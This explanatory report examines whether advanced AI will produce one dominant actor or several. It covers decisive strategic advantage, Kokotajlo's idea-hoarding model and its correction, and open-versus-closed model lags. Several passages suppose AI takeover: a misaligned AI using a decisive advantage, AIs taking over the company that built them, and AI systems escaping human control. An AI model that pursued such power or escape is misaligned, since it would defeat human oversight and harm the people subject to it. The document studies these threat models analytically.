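# Will advanced AI produce one dominant actor or several? The mechanisms behind the forecasts

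## What a forecast of one or many dominant actors claims

In forecasts about advanced AI, an outcome is unipolar if a single actor shapes the long-run future and no other actor can stop it, and multipolar if two or more actors keep enough power to constrain each other. An actor is whatever a forecaster counts as one decision-maker: a company, a state, a bloc of states, or an AI system that pursues its own goals. The question of which outcome to expect usually comes up in discussions of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, because some forecasters expect a small lead at the start to become a very large one by the end.

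The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, where scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two, or more than two centres of power, according to the wiki of the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for effective altruists. People who write about AI tend to drop "bipolar". *Multipolar Scenarios*, a one-line reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition, a standoff between an American and a Chinese AI programme would be multipolar, though a diplomat would call it bipolar. "Unipolar" also has a stricter meaning in the AI literature. Many scholars called the world of the 1990s unipolar because the United States had no equal, even though Russia could still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons and the United States could not have dictated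 the long-run future to Russia.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the single-actor outcome a "singleton", a term still in use. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. According to Bostrom, a singleton could form through conquest, because all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, or because a moral code spreads that tells its followers to favor each other, which can make it worthwhile for everyone else to adopt the code too. He held that people inside a singleton could pursue goals as varied as those of citizens in a liberal state.

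Philosophers disagree about whether one dominant actor or several would be better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, suppose that each new powerful, goal-seeking AI system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. They concede that the comparison could reverse if the surviving systems fought each other for long periods and humans became the civilian casualties. In his essay, Bostrom makes the main argument for the opposing view, which is that a singleton could stop arms races and other contests that no participant can leave on its own. He also notes that if a singleton goes bad,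 a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

### Who counts as one actor, and when

Suppose that in 2030 three American and two Chinese companies run AI systems of about equal ability. There are five actors if we count companies and two if we count states. If we count AI systems, there are five if each company runs many copies of one model and the copies share its goals, and perhaps thousands if the copies do not share goals. Over the next two decades the American government merges the three American companies into one programme, which pulls ahead, and by 2050 nobody in China can block its actions. A forecaster who predicted many rivals in 2030 and another who predicted one winner in 2050 would both be right. If the programme's AI systems had meanwhile escaped American control and split into three hostile camps, the count for 2050 would be three.

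Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, asked readers which variables matter most for how AI goes. They listed polarity, meaning whether one organisation or many will control transformative AI systems. An entry in *Poll* raises cases that this definition leaves unclear, such as when all the relevant organisations sit within one political bloc, or when humans form a single faction while the AIs divide into several, or the reverse. Since the world may pass from one type to another, the entry narrows the question to whether the world is unipolar or multipolar "in the crucial period", which forecasters still have to date.

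A company and its government are especially hard to classify as one actor or two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI. It treats the government as the actor, although companies build the AI, and gives three reasons. First, the government can buy what it needs, and the paper points to defence awards, with a ceiling of 200 million dollars, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, the government may draw closer to the companies later. Third, foreign governments may believe that the companies and the government are one actor, whatever their real relationship. The paper reports that Chinese military researchers took AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players, as evidence of American state power. A government that thinks this way will respond to a company's lead as if it were a state's.

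A world of many AI systems under one set of rules is harder to classify. Two participants in an online forum exchange reached opposite answers before they noticed that they were using different definitions. A proponent of the unipolar view put the chance of a unipolar takeoff between 50 and 90 percent. The proponent counted a takeoff as unipolar if a single AI, or a family of copies, was far ahead of the rest, or if several AIs had values so alike that serious failures of cooperation were out of the question. A sceptic preferred to call a world multipolar whenever its agents' values differ in more than trivial ways, and thought that small differences in training data would be enough to cause this. Without learning anything new about AI, the proponent agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not on the sceptic's definition.

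The sceptic then pointed out that the count depends on the level of analysis. People treat the United States as one actor although it contains 330 million individuals with their own values, and even one person has conflicting emotions. Many AIs that agreed on an overarching system of government could likewise count as one. The proponent replied that the distinction matters to people because they fear conflict and failed cooperation, so parts should count as separate actors where serious conflict between them is possible. The sceptic largely came to agree, because observers are more inclined to see many entities where conflict between them is a real possibility.

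The proposal is useful because it ties the count to something with consequences. But it also builds a prediction about conflict into the definition, so nobody can count the actors before judging how they will get along. People who mainly fear that AIs will jointly push humans aside would want several peaceful AIs counted as one, since that outcome seems just as bad to them, and the test does this. For people who hope that competing AIs will keep each other honest, the number of separate systems matters only if those systems would oppose each other.

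The answer can depend as much on the date as on the choice of actor. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That argument gives no date for a singleton, so a person could accept it and still expect several rival powers to survive the arrival of advanced AI intact.

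### Having a decisive advantage and using it

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to produce one dominant actor. A project has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay treats the claim that AI could give one of today's superpowers such an advantage as a separate thesis that needs its own defence.

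Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the time and the opponents. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI could plausibly be decisive against competitors who have only current AI, but not against competitors whose systems are slightly behind. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an AI that is decisive against a nuclear-armed state would have to undermine that state's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

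Patell and Guest adopt a more recent definition, from forthcoming work by Coates, under which a state must be able to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A country that could impose its will for five years, until others caught up, would not meet this definition, though it would arguably meet Bostrom's original one. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether any country could obtain such an advantage through AI.

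Having the advantage is also different from using it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) separates a decisive advantage, which would let its holder stop all other AI programmes by threat or military force, from the act of stopping them, which would make the holder's dominance permanent. Patell and Guest call the extreme use "trampling", meaning that one country uses its advantage to threaten another's survival. Their paper is about how a country that could trample its rivals might convince them that it will not, which assumes that a country can have this ability without using it.

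The usual historical example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about a widely read AI scenario, describes it as an advantage that would have brought automatic victory, but the United States gave it up, although the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947. An attack might not have brought victory, however. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and replenished its small stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, had decent air defences, and might have responded by overrunning the rest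 of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world this way, any small group inside it would have found that hard.

Those who think an AI would behave differently from the American government rely on another of Bostrom's arguments. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his claim that many of the factors that keep humans from exploiting a decisive advantage do not apply to artificial systems. For example, humans hesitate to stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI without that aversion might accept the gamble. The argument depends on how the AI values risk, so a forecaster who relies on it needs to give a reason to expect such an AI.

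### Four questions behind every forecast

A forecast of one winner or of several takes a position on four matters, whether or not its author writes them down.

**Does a lead grow or shrink?** Followers can narrow the gap by copying, hiring, stealing and investing. A leader may be able to widen it by using its AI to build better AI, or by spending its earnings on more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a modelling study from the American research organisation RAND, uses its title to mean a situation in which the gap widens through economic feedback alone or with help from self-improving AI. The study finds that early leads fade under some conditions and that modest ones compound under others.

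**Can the leader turn a lead into control?** Grace's post suggested that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even that increase would yield only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objected that a project need not outproduce everyone if it can overpower a few well-chosen targets, such as armies. Christiano did allow that the kinds of resources that matter could change abruptly. For example, if the capacity to do AI research suddenly became what counted, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 percent.

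A forecast of one or many dominant actors depends partly on how rivals respond to the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states which feared a decisive shift in power have historically resorted to preventive war, and gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Rivals might also turn to sabotage or negotiate an agreement. Because they act on what they believe, even a lead that could never have become decisive may provoke an attack. A forecaster who projects only the leader's progress makes the strong, unstated assumption that rivals will do nothing.

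A forecast also depends on whether separate actors stay separate. Governments can absorb companies, states can form blocs, and AI systems with similar values can agree to act as one, so a unipolar outcome may come about without any one actor taking the lead. A single actor can also divide. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites work on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power within a country, in which case the state that won the race would no longer be the one to benefit.

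Two people can make the same forecast for quite different reasons. One may expect several surviving powers because ideas leak and leads close within months. Another may expect leads to grow enormous but still predict several powers, because the threat of nuclear retaliation keeps any of them from eliminating the others. Evidence that leads are widening would change the first person's forecast a lot and the second's hardly at all.

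### Why people ask for the answers to be stated

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin with the argument most people make first. The first powerful AI to seek power will want to prevent others from gaining as much, and it will succeed if it grows strong quickly relative to the time until the second such AI appears. They call this a "natural first thought" that "leaves much to be desired in terms of clarity and specificity". It leaves open how many quantities matter and how to turn probabilities for their values into a probability of a single winner. Their own model compares the time an attack takes with the time a defence takes and the second AI's lag. In the model's simplest form, the length of takeoff cancels out if it is the same for both AIs.

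Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that nobody can give precise values to their quantities, so they work with ranges and probabilities. Writing a mechanism down still helps, because two people who disagree can find the quantity on which they differ and look for evidence about it.

RAND similarly complains that economic debates over whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence lasts often rely on "competing intuitions without a shared framework" for telling a temporary gain from one that reinforces itself. Meanwhile, governments' choices about research budgets, supply-chain rules and limits on the spread of technology may rest on unstated assumptions about whether a lead will last. A government that spends heavily to protect a lead that would have vanished anyway wastes the money and may alarm its rivals. If it assumes that leads always fade, it may wait until the follower can no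 longer catch up.

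## How the spread of ideas lengthens or shortens a lead

A lead in AI lasts only while rivals lack something the leader knows or owns, and knowledge tends to spread. Economists call the spread of a capability from one actor to others diffusion, and RAND's study of lasting economic leads includes a separate parameter for it. Forecasters who expect several powerful actors often argue that, if takeoff lasts for years and many projects take part, the projects will stay too close together for any one to dominate.

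In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, described a way one project could pull away regardless. He afterwards found an error in his argument that reversed most of its conclusion. The error is easy to follow because he had stated the mechanism as a small model.

### How one project could win a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed for the sake of argument a gradual takeoff, with a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a slogan he had heard from Paul Christiano. He still argued that there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He worried that a badly aligned AI inside the leading project might use that advantage, but he did not predict that a human group would.

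He first considered how large a lead such an advantage requires, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have outrated the whole world of 30 years earlier by at least 400 points. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes would easily defeat planes built 30 years earlier. He thought that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating everyone else combined.

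If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and progress in a takeoff is 10 to 100 times faster, the same progress would take 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of that length should be enough.

Critics disputed the historical premise. One argued that the Germany of 1939 depended on trade and supplies that did not exist in 1910, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. The same critic pointed to Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989. The American invasion in 2001 therefore came close to a real 30-year gap, and it ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have captured western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed. He accepted the Afghan case but was unsure what it implied for AI. His 30-year figure rests on a few thought experiments, and he said he was no historian. The range of 0.3 to 3 years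 depends on that figure, so it has the same weakness.

He also had to explain how any project could get so far ahead, since nobody managed it during the Industrial Revolution. People often told him that a project could pull away only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. His toy model was meant to show that this is wrong:

1. Several projects do research, and each discovers ideas at its own rate.
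2. When a project discovers an idea, it either publishes the idea or hoards it. Everyone can use a published idea. Only the discoverer can use a hoarded one, unless another project finds it independently.
3. Each project therefore works with all the public ideas plus its own hoard.
4. A project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

Suppose there are 900 public ideas, the leader hoards 100, and nine rivals hoard 50 each. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and each rival only 950, so the leader is ahead of every rival even though together they have 1,350. The fourth step, which Kokotajlo said in 2019 he had left out and later added, widens the gap, because the project with the most ideas finds new ones fastest.

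Hoarding ideas lengthens a lead only if they don't leak. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase a little in a takeoff, but nowhere near 10 or 100 times, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also doubted that projects would have to sell their discoveries quickly to survive. DeepMind was then costing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year, and he thought a leader could run on money from investors or a government for about five years.

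In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, using public research but no longer contributing to it. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He wrote that six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That implies progress 30 to 300 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, but he had initially assumed 10 to 100 times faster. Under that initial assumption, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

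### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained that he had mistakenly confused two ways of measuring a lead. A lead in ideas is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. When everyone discovers things faster, a month's lead requires more ideas, so a lead that stays constant in ideas shrinks in time.

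Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 25 ideas a month. The follower is four months behind. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster and the gap remains 100 ideas, the follower gains 250 a month and catches up in about 12 days. To stay four months ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

The 2019 argument assumed that as progress accelerated, the necessary lead would shrink while the actual lead stayed the same. A project might be three years ahead at the industrial pace when it needs to be 30 years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the necessary lead falls to three years, and a lead that was still three years long would be enough. But if the project has only the same hoard of ideas as before, its lead falls to under four months. That is still a tenth of what it needs, so the acceleration has not helped.

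A lead in time survives if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car always reaches each point three seconds after the first. In the toy model, a project that uses only its own ideas makes progress in proportion to its stock of ideas, so the stock grows exponentially. If the stock doubles every year and the follower is four months behind, the follower always has about 79 percent as many ideas as the leader. The gap is about 206 ideas when the leader has 1,000, and about 1,650 three years later, when the leader has 8,000. The follower would stay four months behind even if progress became ten times faster, as long as each project's speed depended only on how far along it was.

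Real projects draw on public research, so Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes 10 percent of its discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public sources. In his comparison, 90 percent of the first car's acceleration now comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. For example, the leader might gain 300 ideas a year, of which 270 are public and 30 its own, while the follower gains the same 270 and 25 of its own. If the follower is 100 ideas behind, it needs about four months to reach the leader's current position, and the gap grows by 5 ideas a year. If all research then runs ten times faster, the gap after a year is 150 ideas, but the follower gains 2,950 a year and can cover it in about 19 days. The lead is then larger in ideas but shorter in time.

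Kokotajlo concluded from this that if a leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the original post's core argument now led to something close to the opposite conclusion, because an automatic force makes a decisive advantage unlikely when many projects share in the takeoff. He still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no derivation for that figure, but the outcome in the model depends on the leader's own share of the discoveries that drive its progress. AI systems that speed up their developer's research could raise that share considerably.

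A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky" on this point. If ideas are what matter, a leader needs a fixed amount of exclusive discoveries, equal to about 30 years of industrial-era progress, and a faster pace helps only if it gives the leader more of them. Kokotajlo knew of no data that would settle the question.

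Another commenter noted that the model treats all ideas as interchangeable, although research gains come quickly when a new line of work opens and slowly later. A project could be slightly ahead overall but far ahead in one capability. If that capability were hacking, for example, the project's average lead would be a poor guide to what it could do.

### Whether secrets escape as fast as research speeds up

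In Kokotajlo's corrected model, the lead shrinks because most useful ideas become public. One reply was that publication, leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. If so, a leader could accumulate far more secrets before they got out. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but did not know whether it was enough to outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

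The length of a lead can depend heavily on how quickly secrets spread. Suppose a leader finds a tenth of the ideas it uses, each of its secrets takes a year to reach the follower, and the follower has no secrets of its own. The follower then lacks one year of the leader's in-house discoveries, which is a tenth of a year's total progress, so it trails by about five weeks. If research becomes ten times faster and secrets still take a year to spread, the follower lacks ten times as many ideas but also gains ideas ten times as fast, so it still trails by about five weeks. If secrets also spread ten times faster, the lag falls to about four days.

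On these assumptions, the lead equals the leader's share of discoveries multiplied by the time a secret lasts. A leader with a 30 percent share whose secrets last a year would be about 0.3 years ahead. That is at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, and it would be enough only if progress were 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

A team that stole a rival's code might also need months to learn to work with it as skilfully as its authors, and in a fast takeoff those months would matter a great deal. Others expected automated testing to speed up this learning along with everything else.

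Critics also doubted that a leader could afford to keep its technology to itself. A project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than competitors who sell theirs, and in a fast-growing economy the investors who could fund it one year may be relatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this argument, but thought a government would avoid the problem if it taxed a booming economy to fund a secret project. A company can also sell access to its system without disclosing how it works, as Google does with search.

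Followers might also pool their ideas and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and because a large coalition has more trouble keeping secrets than a single company does. He added that a coalition tight enough to succeed would in effect be a single project, so its success would also produce one dominant actor.

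### Companies and states

Christiano agreed that one of the largest states could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He rejected the same argument about companies. A company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and he thought an actor of that size would be a coalition of states.

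A related objection was that the 30-year figure comes from large countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would need a much longer lead than a great power to dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro soon did much the same in Peru.

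In his review, Kokotajlo argued that he and Christiano had been talking past each other. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and through "some skullduggery", rather than by fighting the United States. In the scenarios he imagined, AIs that the company had built or bought had usually taken over the company first.

The reply makes the size of the company's army irrelevant, but it also changes the kind of lead the company needs. The company would need an advantage in persuasion, money or inside access to capture its own government, and would have to use it before officials noticed and nationalised the company. Defeating a rival state would instead require the company's country to have better weapons or a stronger economy. A lead on general tests of AI ability is weak evidence of either kind of advantage. Christiano's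 concession is easier to apply because researchers measure the gap between the leading American and Chinese models.

### How far behind the followers are

The lead in AI capability has recently passed back and forth between Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's best model in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it in December, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took it back in March. Most of these leads were about one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores, and no company in that period had a clear advantage over the one in second place.

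Open-weight models give a measure of how long a capability stays exclusive. Anyone can download and run them, so an ability that appears in one is available to almost everybody. Government institutes compare them with closed models, which only their developers can run. The table includes results from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

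| Follower and period | What the tests cover | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability (ECI) | 3 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General ability (ECI) | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Suite of several domains | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 | AISI |
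| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General ability (ECI) | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Older cases are similar. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a capable open equivalent four months later.

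Much of the variation in the table comes from the method. Epoch's four-month figure uses a lenient test. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date whose leading closed model it plausibly matches, meaning that the open model beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The open models were also about 8 points behind on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

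The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched, on 70 short cyber tasks, a closed model released five months earlier. It did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier in simulated attacks on a corporate network, which require a model to carry out a long chain of steps by itself. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind on its broader suite. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers of these models tend to optimise for such tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though it adds that faulty hosting of open models may make the private gap look too large.

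The gap can look almost closed when measured on a different scale. Stanford HAI (2026), the Stanford institute that publishes the annual AI Index report, listed scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and DeepSeek 1,424. On an Elo scale, a 79-point lead means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 61 percent of the time. Business Today (2026) quotes the same report's statement that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The average voter may see little difference between two models that differ greatly on hard research or hacking tasks.

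Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026, did well on many general tests but much worse on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. When the institutes asked models to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier.

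All these lags are measured backwards, as the time since the leader was where the follower is today, whereas Kokotajlo's lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on ECI, measured backwards. The analyst projected that Chinese models would need about 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, or somewhat under nine months if the steepest individual company trends continued. These forward figures are much less certain because they depend on trend lines and on the analyst's own estimate of Mythos Preview's score. They are larger because the leader had just made an unusually big advance.

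The same difference appears on another composite of test scores, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspected that this index no longer represents the frontier well. He described open models as perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

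### Distillation and theft

Followers keep within months of the leaders despite having much less computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its author, Anson Ho, examined how poorer companies might make up for the difference.

Developers that are behind can reconstruct what others have discovered. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. Knowing that something is possible can be much of what helps followers. But richer companies also copy from poorer ones, especially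 from open models, and hire away their researchers. Ho therefore doubted that this kind of copying could offset a tenfold difference in computing power.

Ho found more promise in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek's R1 answered 71.5 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, reached 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 33.8 percent. Copying R1 this way takes about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Ho reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. He guessed that distillation lets a follower approach broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, though probably not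 ten times less. A distilled model may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. Learning to reason across many settings usually also takes large-scale training by trial and error.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and it treats Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tasks as support for the charge. The cyber results are weak evidence by themselves. A copied model might well be weakest where the original refuses to answer, but a developer who cared less about hacking than about coding would produce the same pattern.

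Outright theft leaves even less public evidence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI companies, whom he did not name, tell him that the Chinese government has probably already penetrated those companies. Chinese models have still trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if the experts are right, either the spies are not taking the most useful material or the recipients lack the computing power to exploit it quickly. A thief who copied the parameters of a finished model would get that model's abilities at once, and the lag would vanish until the leader finished its next one.

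### What today's lag implies for a takeoff

The measurements are evidence against the view that one company is already years ahead of its competitors. They also show that, under present conditions, the leaders' secrets either do not stay secret for long or account for only a small part of what makes a model good.

Those conditions depend on the leaders' choices. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and reconstruction is easier when a company has shown what its system can do. A leader that kept its models and their abilities secret, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, would close off both. Some of this is happening already. Epoch warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the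 company announced it. No comparison of released models can include those weeks. AISI also warns that its result of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

If a follower stayed four months behind while progress became ten times faster, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. If, as Kokotajlo assumes, a lead of 30 industrial-era years is decisive, a four-month lead becomes decisive once progress is 90 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and a seven-month lead once it is a little over 50 times faster. But if the follower stays the same number of ideas behind, a tenfold speedup shortens the four-month lag to 12 days, and the leader gains nothing from the acceleration.

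The lag might not fall as far as 12 days, because, as Ho points out, even a follower who learned a rival's methods instantly would need to run its own training. He puts this at about three months for the sake of argument. Unless training runs became shorter as research sped up, the follower could get closer only by stealing or downloading the finished model. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

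We can't yet tell which of these patterns will hold, because AI progress has not sped up by close to a factor of ten. With such a speedup, the lag in months should fall roughly in proportion if most useful ideas are spreading, and barely change if the leaders are keeping them to themselves. Outsiders can check this only if the leaders keep releasing their best models.

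## AI systems that speed up AI research

In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a leader stays far ahead only if it makes a large share of the discoveries that drive its own progress. A laboratory whose AI systems did most of its research might reach that share. Forecasts of a single winner most often rely on a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at AI research, so whoever starts first pulls away from the rest.

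The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now usually call this recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not only through a program that rewrites its own code. It counts as a loop if each round's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

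### When the loop speeds up and when it runs down

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI systems can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to testing the finished model. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips used for training can then run a great many copies. For a leading model in 2025, the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and Eth and Davidson expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The copies would look for better software, which here means everything except the hardware, including the model's design, the training method, the data, and the programs around the model. Better software would let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which would look for further improvements.

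New chips are slow to make, so Eth and Davidson ask whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research through better software alone, with hardware held fixed. They call accelerating progress on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

Their toy example measures progress in research papers. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four finish the third in just over a month. If this pattern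 continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months in the model. Real progress would slow down as it approached physical limits.

When AI systems do the research, doubling the software also doubles the workforce, so progress holds a steady pace if each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times the software doubles when total research to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

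Suppose software quality, S, is proportional to R^r, where R is all the research done so far. Once AI systems do the research, R grows at a rate proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), which rises as the software improves only if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this to the current yearly improvement of the best systems from software, hardware and spending together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. A loop that fails the condition could still produce a year of very fast progress, but it would not keep accelerating.

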